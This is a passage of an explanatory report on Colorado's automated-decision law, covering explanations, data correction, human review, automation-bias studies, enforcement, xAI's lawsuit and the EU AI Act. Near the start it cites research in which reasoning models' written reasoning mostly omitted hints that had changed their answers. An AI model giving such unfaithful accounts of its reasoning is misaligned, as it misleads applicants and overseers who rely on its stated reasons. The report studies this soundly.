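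Agreement between methods would not prove them right either, because they could share an error. In *Explainability Is Not a Game* (2024), Marques-Silva and Huang constructed models for which the exact values that SHAP estimates rank an input that is irrelevant to a prediction above a relevant one. Careful computation alone therefore cannot guarantee a faithful explanation. Because they built the models to demonstrate this problem, the result does not show how often it occurs with real credit or hiring tools.

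Language models add a further difficulty, because they can write a convincing reason for almost any grade. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and checked how often a model's written reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may well differ for current ones. An employer that has a chatbot grade applicants should still check the chatbot's stated reasons before copying them into a rejection letter.

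A tester can check an explanation by changing the input it names and running the tool again. If a much better payment record doesn't change the score, payment history is a doubtful reason. The check can miss a real reason, for instance when either of two problems would have been enough for a refusal and the tester corrects only one. Firms can avoid much of this difficulty by using a model simple enough to add up by hand, though they may lose some accuracy.

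The August draft requires accurate reasons, so a deployer that repeats whatever its software produces takes a risk, though in practice the risk may be small. A rejected applicant sees one set of reasons for one decision and cannot rerun the model, so errors will mostly be discovered if the attorney general asks deployers how they tested their explanations.

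## Correcting the data and having a human review the decision

Section 1705 of the ADMT Act gives a person two ways to respond to an adverse outcome. They can ask how to obtain the personal data behind the decision and correct anything "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate". They can also ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration, which deployers must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". Both rights apply only after a covered tool has contributed to an adverse outcome, so a tenant whom the landlord accepts on the usual terms cannot use section 1705 to inspect their file.

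Most of the procedure is in the attorney general's rules, under Rule 7 in the August draft and Rule 8 since October. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, from Staney's recruiting newsletter (2026), reports that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026 but that they were not yet final on 3 December. The adopted text still gives deployers ten days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to finish the review.

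### What a person can correct

The Act's literal wording requires a deployer to provide only "instructions" for requesting and correcting data. But the same section refers to a "right to request correction", so a deployer that sent the instructions and then ignored a correction request would have a weak defence. The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law removed the doubt by requiring deployers to provide every specific piece of personal data used in the decision and to correct errors in their own systems.

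Job applicants are excluded from the Privacy Act, and the ADMT Act lifts that exclusion only for correction. The draft's right to see the data matters most to them, since people can hardly correct a record they have never seen. Borrowers' right to correction is less certain, because a bank, which is still exempt from the Privacy Act, could argue that correction "consistent with" that act means no correction at all. That argument would not affect the borrower's right to a human review.

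The correction right does not cover opinions, predictions, scores or "protected evaluations", a term the Act does not define but which may include material such as confidential references. The reason for excluding predictions is fairly clear. A tenant can use a bank statement to prove that a payment record is wrong, but cannot prove today that they will pay on time next year, so a right to correct predictions would come close to letting applicants write their own.

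The rental applicant in the earlier example scored 53 against a pass mark of 65, with a payment rating of 60 that counted for half the total. If the payment record includes a former partner's debt, the applicant can make the landlord remove the debt but cannot demand a different score. Under the August draft, the applicant can then ask the landlord to repeat the decision with the corrected data and send the applicant the result. If the payment rating rises to 84, the score reaches 65 and the applicant passes. If it rises only to 80, the score is 63, which is below the pass mark, and the applicant still needs a human to review the case.

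Facts are harder to separate from scores when one tool's output is another tool's input. A landlord who feeds a credit score into screening software does not have to correct that score, so the applicant has to ask the credit bureau to fix the underlying error. A supervisor's rating of two out of five is an opinion, but if a colleague's rating is in the wrong employee's personnel file, that is a factual error the employee should be able to correct.

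The best figures on how often corrections change a score are old and concern credit reports. For a 2012 report to Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people check their credit reports with expert help and dispute apparent errors. About one in five had a report changed, slightly more than one in ten had a score change, and about one in twenty had a score change by more than 25 points. Correction therefore does nothing for most people with a low score, but consumer credit is such a large market that one in twenty is still a lot of people.

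### Scores that people can see, and data held elsewhere

The October draft confirmed that people cannot correct scores, but it required deployers to disclose a person's final score, rank or prediction on request. Crenshaw (2026), for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that disclosure could help competitors or fraudsters work out how a model operates, and wanted deployers to reveal only the categories of data behind the score. One person's score reveals very little about a model, although thousands might reveal more. An applicant who saw only the categories would be unable to notice that a clean record had produced a terrible score, which is the kind of problem human review is for.

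Often someone other than the deployer holds the incorrect data. In that case, the October draft gave the deployer fifteen days to send a list of every third party that holds the data, with what each one holds and how to exercise rights with it. Crenshaw said this was more than deployers can reasonably track, and asked for them to have 45 days and to have to name only their direct supplier.

His concern about the deadline is reasonable for a firm with many vendors. But the list is worth keeping in some form, because if a landlord corrects only their own copy of an eviction record, the screening company can still sell the same error to the next landlord.

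The August draft also favoured the person on proof. A deployer may ask for documents if it needs them to judge a correction, but must explain why it needs them. If the deployer got the data from someone else and has nothing to support the data's accuracy, the person's own statement is enough. The draft didn't specify whether a data broker's bare entry counts as support. If it does, the rule will rarely help anyone.

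### Making a request

Under the August draft, the adverse-outcome disclosure must link directly to the instructions and give a postal address or toll-free number. Someone who uses the phone or post must receive the instructions within 24 hours. The deployer must accept requests at any time of day by at least two methods, one of which must be online if the deployer has a website or app. A person able to process the requests must regularly monitor each method.

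The same mechanism must accept requests for data, correction and review, and let the person explain what they contest and add evidence. SIFMA asked the attorney general to let large firms handle all requests through one central team instead of a separate channel for each product. The August text doesn't seem to prevent that.

A deployer has 45 days to say what it has done about a request for data or correction. If it refuses, it must give its grounds and explain how to appeal. It must also suspend the adverse outcome "where possible" while it corrects the data or reviews the decision. This could help a tenant whose lease is ending, who would stay in their home during the suspension, but it probably won't help a new applicant, because few landlords will accept that they must keep a flat empty for six weeks.

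### What makes a human review meaningful

The Act defines meaningful human review by what the reviewer can do, what they know and what they actually do. The August draft added detail on most of these elements.

| Element in the Act | What the August draft added |
|---|---|
| Authority to approve, modify or override the decision | No steering by upper management, and protection from retaliation |
| Considers relevant, available primary evidence | Enough knowledge of the subject for the seriousness of the harm |
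| Training | Must cover accuracy and objectivity, the information the tool considers, and the subject itself |
| Does not default to the output | No definition, but ADMT "may not assist" in the review |
| Enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, types of input and principal factors | A record of the reviewer's access to that information |

A call-centre employee who can only read the file aloud does not meet the authority requirement. A manager who can reverse the refusal but looks only at the tool's summary has not considered the primary evidence, which is the payslips and references. The landlord's reviewer also depends on the vendor for information, and may be unable to meet the definition if the screening company never explains the main factors behind a score.

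The requirement that the reviewer not default to the tool's output is the most important element and the hardest to check. Reviewers may agree with the tool, and careful ones often will, so a letter upholding the output doesn't show whether the reviewer weighed the evidence or agreed out of habit.

Under the draft, the reviewer should also be independent "whenever feasible", meaning they did not make the original decision and do not work under the person who did. Ogletree Deakins (2026) advises employers to start identifying and training these reviewers now. A landlord with no staff would presumably have to review their own decision.

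According to Staney, the adopted rules still bar AI from assisting in a review. The August ban covered "ADMT", which excludes tools that only summarise or organise information, so a reviewer could probably still use software to condense a long file. The August ban is also hard to reconcile with another part of the same rule, which allows a review to consist of repairing the tool and running it again.

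### Checking the tool or checking the evidence

Under the August draft, the reviewer first decides what kind of review could change the outcome. If the tool may have malfunctioned, the review can consist of fixing it and repeating the decision. If the tool lacked important information or was wrong for the case, the reviewer should normally look at the evidence the person supplied.

In two of the draft's examples, a property company refuses to renew a lease because its software predicts that the tenant will not pay. In one, the software counted rental violations even though an investigation had cleared the tenant of them. The software cannot take the investigation into account, so rerunning it would not help, and the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence. In the other, the data is correct and the tenant has a spotless record, which suggests that the software is faulty. The reviewer should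 have it audited, and if the company cannot fix it, a person must reassess the evidence.

A third example is much more lenient. A shop refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for a review. Once the reviewer confirms that the software worked and that the credit score was below the threshold, no further review is necessary. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines review as a person considering the available primary evidence. A firm could cite the example to answer most complaints with a test of its software, even though the customer may have wanted somebody to consider more than the score.

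Crenshaw, by contrast, argued that the October draft was more prescriptive than the statute, which he said requires only a trained person with authority to override. His summary omits the statute's requirements on evidence and information and its ban on defaulting to the output. His objection is stronger for details that are not in the statute, such as the August provisions on steering by management.

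### When a deployer may refuse

The words "to the extent commercially reasonable" suggest that a deployer should scale a review down before refusing it altogether. The August draft listed seven factors, none of them decisive:

- the type of review required;
- the size of the harm;
- whether the harm is reversible;
- the value of looking at the primary evidence;
- the deployer's size and capacity;
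- the extra cost and technical feasibility;
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

The deployer has to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. If an employer's software rejects 280 applicants, 50 of them ask for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take about 17 hours in total, which a large employer would struggle to call unreasonable. A bank that refuses 100,000 card applications a year and receives requests at the same rate would need about 6,000 hours, or three to four full-time reviewers. But each review costs the same in both cases, and the draft refers to "marginal" cost, so SIFMA's proposed exception for high-volume decisions is difficult to justify on cost alone.

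The draft presumes that human review is reasonable after a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". A deployer can rebut this only by showing that the review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. SIFMA wanted "basic human need" to mean food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and to exclude lending decisions. That definition is awkward for mortgages, which people take out to get shelter. Ogletree Deakins thought the presumption could cover the loss of a job, which SIFMA's definition would leave out.

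The August draft requires a deployer to give grounds and offer an appeal when it refuses to provide or correct data, but does not clearly require either when it refuses a human review as commercially unreasonable. In that case, the person might receive little more than the ten-day confirmation.

Lenders worried mainly about time. AFSA welcomed the deadlines of ten and 45 days, which match California's, but said its members had too little time to build a review function. In October, EPIC and its partners still thought the draft was too easy on deployers. Kerry Thornhill's objection to vague reasons, published by Contestability, also applies to reviews, since a store-card customer who is told only that the reason was "credit score" can't tell what evidence to submit.

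### Experiments on people who see the advice first

All of this assumes that a trained person with the right documents will notice when a tool is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the role these policies give them. He also warned that the policies can make a flawed tool look acceptable.

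In most experiments, participants see a recommendation and then make the original decision, which is also the stage at which the EU AI Act's oversight duties apply. In a University of Washington study, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen candidates for 16 occupations. The résumés were matched for quality, and names and affiliations signalled race. Some participants worked alone, while others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was either neutral or favoured one racial group. Without AI, or with the neutral version, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. With a biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

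Some participants followed biased recommendations even though they rated them as poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand raised the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by 13%. The participants were not recruiters filling a real vacancy. The experiment shows how much advice affects choices between equally good candidates, but not whether people would pass over an obviously better one.

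Automated suggestions can also mislead professionals whose task has a right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. Expertise helped, which supports the August draft's requirement for subject knowledge, but even the most experienced radiologists misgraded most of the images with wrong suggestions, where human review was needed.

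*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the human was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers more encouraging evidence from a real workplace, a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania whose software had displayed some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller, so they knew things about the case that the score could not reflect.

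### Evidence about appeals after a decision

A Colorado review differs from these experiments in ways that could make it more or less effective. The reviewer considers a decision that the consumer has contested, often with new evidence, and under the August draft should not be the person who made it. But the reviewer also knows that the firm has already decided against the consumer, and reversing a colleague may be harder than disagreeing with software. Few experiments seem to test this situation directly, so the results above do not prove that appeals fail.

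Health insurance appeals provide some practical evidence about human review. The health-policy organisation KFF (2025) reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* that Medicare Advantage insurers, which are private insurers for older Americans, fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 81.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part. The figures do not separate automated refusals from others, but they show that a company's own reviewers will reverse many of its decisions when people appeal.

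The figures also show that a right to appeal does little for people who never use it. Multiplying the appeal rate by the reversal rate shows that about 9.6% of all refusals were reversed. Nobody knows how many of the uncontested refusals were wrong. The reversal rate on appeal can't be used to estimate this, because people with strong cases and helpful doctors are probably more likely to appeal.

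The evidence suggests that Colorado's review will work best when the person supplies information the tool lacked, as with the tenant who was cleared of the violations. It is least likely to work when the reviewer rereads the same inputs with the score in view. A deployer could reduce that risk by having the reviewer record an assessment of the evidence before seeing the score, but the August draft did not require this.

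### Telling a real review from a rubber stamp

The August draft requires deployers to record who reviewed the case and when, the reviewer's authority and training, what evidence and information about the tool they had, and whether they changed the result and why. When responding to the person, deployers must also give reasons specific to the evidence.

A reversal rate of zero is suspicious only after enough reviews. Suppose one contested decision in ten is wrong and the reviewer catches every error. The chance of no reversals in ten reviews is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a small landlord who has never changed a decision may have done nothing wrong. In 100 reviews the chance is about 1 in 38,000. But the real error rate is unknown, and a firm with an excellent tool should have few reversals. A high reversal rate could mean diligent reviewers or a bad tool. Firms may also reverse a few inexpensive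 cases for appearances. They have another reason to do so, since Staney reports that the adopted rules count past decisions against a tool's output as evidence that the output did not control the result.

**Time per case** can help identify the worst reviews. If timestamps show that a reviewer completed 200 reviews in five hours, the reviewer spent an average of 90 seconds on each, too little time to read many bank statements. Longer times are weaker evidence of a careful review, because a file can stay open while nobody is reading it.

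Written reasons are useful when they respond to what the person said. If a tenant sent proof that an investigation had cleared them, the reply should mention the investigation. Using the same paragraph in 50 letters suggests that nobody read the evidence, but varied wording is not much reassurance either, because a chatbot can now write 50 different, very specific paragraphs. Thornhill asked for records of what reviewers considered, which would go further than the August requirement to record the evidence "available" to them.

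A firm can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes, much as the mammography researchers did, by adding files with known errors and counting how many the reviewers find. The August draft did not require such tests. The tests would measure reviewers' attention far better than timestamps do, but only for the kinds of error the firm plants.

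## Who enforces the Colorado law and what threatens it

Under section 1706, only the attorney general can enforce the ADMT Act's duties on documentation, records, notice, correction and review. A landlord who ignores a tenant's request for human review breaks the Act, for example, but the tenant cannot sue over it. The Colorado General Assembly made any breach of the Act a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which district attorneys and injured consumers can ordinarily enforce too. But it also made the parts of that statute that conflict with the attorney general's exclusive authority inapplicable, and provided in two sections that the ADMT Act creates no new private right to sue.

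The tenant can complain to the attorney general's office, which does not have to act on the complaint. The tenant also keeps every claim that existed before. For example, the tenant may have an ordinary deception claim if a landlord's website falsely promises that a person decides every application.

### Sixty days to correct a violation

If the attorney general considers a cure possible, the office must send the firm a notice of violation before suing. The firm then has sixty days from receiving the notice to cure the violation. The attorney general can skip this step by showing that the firm violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly. When a violation comes to light during an ongoing case, a court may reduce the penalty if the firm cured the violation within sixty days of written notice.

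The Act does not define a cure. A landlord who forgot to post the advance notice can post it tomorrow, but that does not help people who have already applied. A late human review can reverse a refusal, but by then someone else may be living in the flat. If curing a violation only means complying from now on, most firms can do it cheaply. If it means undoing the harm, many violations cannot be cured, and the attorney general could sue over them at once.

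The cure provisions, which guarantee firms a warning, expire on 1 January 2030. The same subsection requires the attorney general to report to the legislature each January, starting in 2028, on the cases filed, the cure periods offered and the cure periods that firms missed. The repeal covers the whole subsection, so only two reports would be required, in 2028 and 2029. This is probably an oversight, because the reporting clause refers to "every year thereafter". Unless the legislature fixes it, the public will lose its annual count of enforcement actions.

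### What 77 missing disclosures could cost

The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor. The Consumer Protection Act counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction involved. An employer whose software picks ten people from a pool of 87 owes a disclosure to the other 77. If it sends none, its maximum exposure is:

77 × $20,000 = $1,540,000

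If the employer also failed to post the advance notice, the attorney general could try to add a violation for each of the 87 applicants, which would raise the maximum penalty by $1.74 million. A court could set a far lower figure.

An employer that forgot the 77 disclosures would probably pay nothing if it sent them within sixty days of the warning. But the attorney general might argue that 77 violations are "repeated", in which case the employer would have no right to a warning. Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for a rule limiting "knowing" and "repeated" to systemic or uncorrected non-compliance. That rule would protect an employer that missed one applicant, but might not protect one that missed everybody, since that looks fairly systemic.

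The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time position to implement the Act in the fiscal year ending in June 2027. The maximum penalty for this one employer is 33 times that amount. If each investigation took 100 hours, that staffing would allow about eight investigations a year, but the law applies to every Colorado employer, lender and landlord that uses a covered tool. The department can also use its existing consumer-protection lawyers, who have other statutes to enforce, including the Privacy Act.

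In a cover letter to the October draft rules, quoted by Crenshaw, Attorney General Phil Weiser's office promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" and to "exercise appropriate discretion" while firms come into compliance. Crenshaw objected that the letter defines neither term and does not bind the office later. He wanted the office to put the policy in the rules themselves or stage the deadlines.

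His point about later decisions is sound, because Weiser's second and final consecutive term ends in January 2027 and a successor will make nearly all of the decisions about enforcing the Act. The stated focus also has a practical weakness, since it targets employers that deliberately hide their screening software, and their applicants are the least likely to know they have something to complain about.

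### Discrimination claims and the division of fault

People can sue over discrimination itself under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act and other existing laws. A job applicant who believes a screening tool marked her down because of her race or disability usually has to complain to the state's civil rights agency first. The ADMT Act does not make her claim easier to prove. The disclosure may include her own score, but she needs to know how the tool scored other people, and she will probably learn that only if a court orders the employer or the developer to hand over the data.

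Under section 1707, the developer and the deployer can both be liable, each for its own share of the fault. If a court awards a rejected tenant $100,000 and finds the screening company 60% at fault and the landlord 40%, the company owes $60,000 and the landlord $40,000. The Act does not create joint and several liability, which would let the tenant collect the full amount from either of them. If the company is bankrupt, the tenant may recover only $40,000, unless existing law makes the landlord liable for the rest.

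A tenant might sue only the landlord, perhaps because she does not know who made the software. The Act preserves the ordinary court rules on adding parties to a lawsuit, so the developer could be added too.

The governor's draft of March 2026 would have divided liability more crudely than the enacted law does. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the draft would have made the developer liable if the deployer used the tool as designed, and the deployer liable if it modified the tool or used it in an unintended way. The enacted law also protects developers from liability in the second case. But a deployer that follows the instructions can still share liability, for example if it ignored obvious signs that the tool was rejecting every applicant over 50.

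A developer is protected from liability for unintended uses even if it never told the deployer what the intended uses were. Suppose a company sells a hiring tool without the required documentation, and a landlord uses it to screen tenants, with discriminatory results. The company can argue that it never intended this use, and the landlord alone may be liable for the discrimination. The attorney general could penalise the company for the missing documents, but the penalty would not go to the landlord or the tenant.

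Software contracts often include indemnity clauses, which require one side to pay the other's legal costs and damages. Section 1707 voids any such clause that protects a developer or deployer from damages for its own discriminatory acts under Colorado law. A screening company can no longer use its standard terms to make small landlords pay for a biased model. The one exception lets a developer that has properly documented its tool keep its protection against unintended uses.

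The ban covers only violations of Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, so a clause limited to federal discrimination claims seems to survive, though a rejected applicant will often sue under both federal and state law. Firms can still agree that a vendor will pay any penalty for disclosures that failed because the vendor withheld information. The Act expressly allows insurance, so a developer can pass the cost of its own discrimination to an insurer but not to its customer. Before setting the premium, an insurer at least has a reason to ask whether anyone tested the model. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check existing vendor contracts for terms that may become unenforceable on 1 January 2027.

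### How xAI's lawsuit began

The most immediate obstacle to enforcement is a lawsuit over the 2024 Colorado AI Act, a statute that no longer exists. xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court in Denver on 9 April 2026 to block the act. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* lists six constitutional claims, most about free speech and equal protection and the rest about interstate commerce and vagueness.

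KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that xAI's complaint approvingly quotes Governor Jared Polis's reservations about the 2024 Act and similar concerns from five other prominent Colorado Democrats, including Weiser, the defendant.

The federal government applied to join the case on 24 April. The state did not oppose this, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico allowed it the same day, according to the court docket reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. He had little choice, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case once its attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. Bloomberg Government called the intervention the Trump administration's first move in court to limit the states' power to regulate AI.

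The judge did not consider whether either complaint was right. All three parties asked to suspend the case that same day, because the legislature was about to replace the law.

### What the April order does

Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on 27 April. The parties had agreed to the stay, and he granted it for practical reasons, such as avoiding the cost of litigation. It is not a preliminary injunction, which would have required xAI to show that it was likely to win.

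The effect on the attorney general is much the same, however, because the order forbids him to start enforcement or an investigation over violations of the 2024 Act "or any legislation replacing or amending" it from the same legislative session. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reads this as covering the ADMT Act, and the wording is hard to read any other way. The protection applies to violations up to fourteen days after the court rules on a motion for a preliminary injunction, which xAI has not yet filed.

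The order's wording is not limited to xAI, so it protects other firms too. It binds only the attorney general and covers only this law, so it does not affect private discrimination suits or the Privacy Act's opt-out.

Deployers' duties still begin on 1 January 2027. Suppose the court refuses the injunction on 1 March. The attorney general could then act on violations from 16 March, but the order would still protect a landlord who failed to send a disclosure in February. Read literally, the order gives firms immunity for that earlier period rather than just delaying enforcement. The state might reply that a disclosure the landlord still has not sent is a continuing violation, which would limit the immunity to firms that had corrected their violations.

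xAI has 28 days from the "final adoption" of rules to file its motion and, if necessary, amend its complaint. If the clock started on 19 November, when Weiser adopted the rules according to Staney, xAI must file by 17 December. If it starts only when the rules become final, the deadline is later. Either way, the court is unlikely to rule before the Act takes effect.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, updated on 16 November, lists no motion for an injunction and no amended complaint. The only activity since April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October. If xAI never files, the stay has no end date, and the attorney general would have to ask the court to lift it.

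LawFuel reports that Weiser had separately said he did not intend to enforce either the 2024 Act or its successor until the rulemaking was complete. Completing the rules will end that promise but not the court's order.

### The constitutional arguments

The order suspended the deadline for Colorado's answer, so the docket contains no defence of the law on its merits. The state's likely arguments can only be inferred from existing case law. They are stronger for the ADMT Act than they would have been for the 2024 Act, because the legislature removed most of what xAI attacked. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the amendments may make some or all of the claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on them.

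The equal protection claim is the most likely to disappear. The 2024 Act required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination but excluded uses meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that this exclusion allowed discrimination Colorado approved of. The federal complaint added that the law would itself cause discrimination, because firms would monitor their tools' results by race and sex and adjust the tools to remove any disparities. Bloomberg Government also attributes the free-speech argument to the federal government, but Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes the federal complaint as an equal protection case.

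Colorado could have replied that excluding diversity programmes from a ban does not require anyone to run one. This reply answers the objection to the exclusion better than the objection about incentives, since a firm worried about liability might well adjust its scores by group. The ADMT Act contains neither the duty of care nor the exclusion. Existing anti-discrimination law may still create some of the same pressure to adjust scores, which blocking the ADMT Act would not remove.

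xAI has more grounds for a challenge based on **free speech**. Its complaint, as quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), accused the state of trying to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". The ADMT Act does not regulate the content of a model's answers, but it still requires disclosures from developers and deployers. In *Zauderer* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services. A statement that a landlord uses screening software easily fits that description, but a developer's list of "known harmful or inappropriate uses" fits less well because a company may dispute which uses are harmful.

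**Interstate commerce.** xAI objected that the 2024 Act regulated companies outside Colorado. The state can cite *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, though most of the farms were in other states. A law is not invalid just because it affects business elsewhere. The ADMT Act is most vulnerable to this objection when a Colorado resident applies for a job in Texas, because the employer, the job and the decision may all be outside Colorado.

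The new Act could be challenged as vague because it still relies on terms that a firm cannot measure, such as "commercially reasonable" and "non-de minimis". But courts generally tolerate more uncertainty in business regulation with civil penalties than in criminal law, and the rules give examples. Until 2030, the sixty-day warning also helps the state, because a firm that honestly misread the Act would usually learn of its mistake before facing a penalty.

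xAI would also have to show that the ADMT Act affects it at all. The Act's exclusion for chatbots may well cover Grok, though xAI could answer with the Chamber's argument that a customer's unauthorised use might destroy that exclusion. A final rule that protects developers in that situation would therefore weaken xAI's case as well as satisfying the Chamber.

A second lawsuit gives some idea of how a court might treat a request for an injunction. On 27 July, xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, and the US Justice Department supported the company there too (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law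 passed, but also because the judge found no irreparable harm, and xAI appealed.

The Minnesota ruling does not help Colorado much on the first point, because the Denver court set xAI's timetable. The second point may matter more, because xAI would have trouble showing urgent harm from a law that probably does not cover its main product and normally gives firms sixty days to correct a mistake. But the Minnesota judge did not assess whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question, so the ruling does not indicate how the free-speech claim would fare.

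### Pressure from Washington

The intervention in Colorado followed an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025. The order criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination and set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and to tie some federal broadband money to whether states had such laws. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so the task force has to sue.

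The administration followed the order with a proposed framework for national legislation in March 2026 and the Colorado intervention in April. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a further federal proposal that named Colorado's ban, which the legislature had repealed two months earlier. The federal objections are mostly to rules that might change what a model produces, and the ADMT Act no longer contains any. Its duties to inform people and reconsider decisions are a less obvious target, though some officials may object to any state law on AI.

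Colorado's leaders disagreed about federal pre-emption, the power of federal law to displace state law. EPIC notes that Polis supported a plan by Republicans in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, while Weiser was among the 40 attorneys general who opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill in July 2025.

Later proposals have been narrower. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Most of the ADMT Act would probably survive because it concerns how landlords, employers and lenders use a tool. The developer's duty to describe its training data is at greater risk, although a court could see that as regulating the sale of a product rather than its development. As of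 early December 2026, the three main frontier AI bills in Congress would all leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, and none had passed.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, an older federal statute, may matter more in everyday cases. It bars states from adding requirements on some subjects it already regulates, including the duties of anyone who takes adverse action because of a consumer report. A landlord who refuses a tenant after buying a screening report could argue that the federal act displaces Colorado's longer disclosure. The state could reply that its disclosure concerns the automated tool, not the report. The landlord would have a harder time arguing that the act displaces Colorado's right to human review, which the act does not provide.

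## What the EU AI Act requires for the same decisions

Colorado's ADMT Act mostly regulates what an organisation tells people before a decision and does for them after a bad one. The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) focuses more on how the tool is made. It follows European product-safety law, under which the maker of a lift or a medical device must show that the product meets requirements before selling it. A provider, the EU Act's term for a developer, will have to do much the same for software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

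The Act also covers companies outside the EU that sell their systems there or whose systems produce output used there. A Denver company that sells hiring software to an employer in Berlin is a provider under EU law and a developer under Colorado law.

### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The Act bans practices with unacceptable risk, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and imposes limited transparency duties on others, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. All other systems are minimal-risk and have almost no duties. The level depends on what a system is used for, so a language model that writes menus can be minimal-risk, while a product that uses the same model to grade job applicants is high-risk.

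To fall under the Act, the software must first be an "AI system", meaning it infers from its input how to produce an output. A points formula that people wrote in advance is ADMT in Colorado but probably not an AI system in the EU. Software that learned the points from past data is more likely to qualify as one.

Nine practices are banned. The bans closest to the decisions that Colorado regulates cover:

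- social scoring that leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data, such as a face, to deduce things like race, religion or trade-union membership;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

The EU AI Act bans social scoring only when a system evaluates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated setting. A landlord whose software marked applicants down for their behaviour on a dating site could fall under the ban, but a lender that scores borrowers on their repayment history normally would not.

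Colorado's ADMT Act bans nothing outright. An employer in Colorado could use software that infers emotions from applicants' faces if it gave the required notices and did not break discrimination law. The same software would be illegal in the EU, because the Commission's guidelines apply the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace to recruitment.

### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first applies if the system is a safety component of a product such as a lift, or is itself such a product, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Diagnostic software can be high-risk in this way. The second applies if the system's intended use is listed in Annex III, which Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) reproduces.

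The list covers eight areas, but only specified uses within each. It overlaps with Colorado's seven domains as follows.

| Colorado domain | Uses listed in Annex III | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Admission, grading, choosing a level of education, detecting cheating in exams | The EU also covers exam monitoring |
| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring, allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits | The EU also covers targeted job advertisements and self-employed workers |
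| Housing | None specifically | Some tools may qualify as credit scoring or as part of public assistance |
| Financial and lending services | Creditworthiness and credit scores, except for detecting fraud | Colorado's domain is broader than credit |
| Insurance | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | The EU omits car and home insurance, and claims handling |
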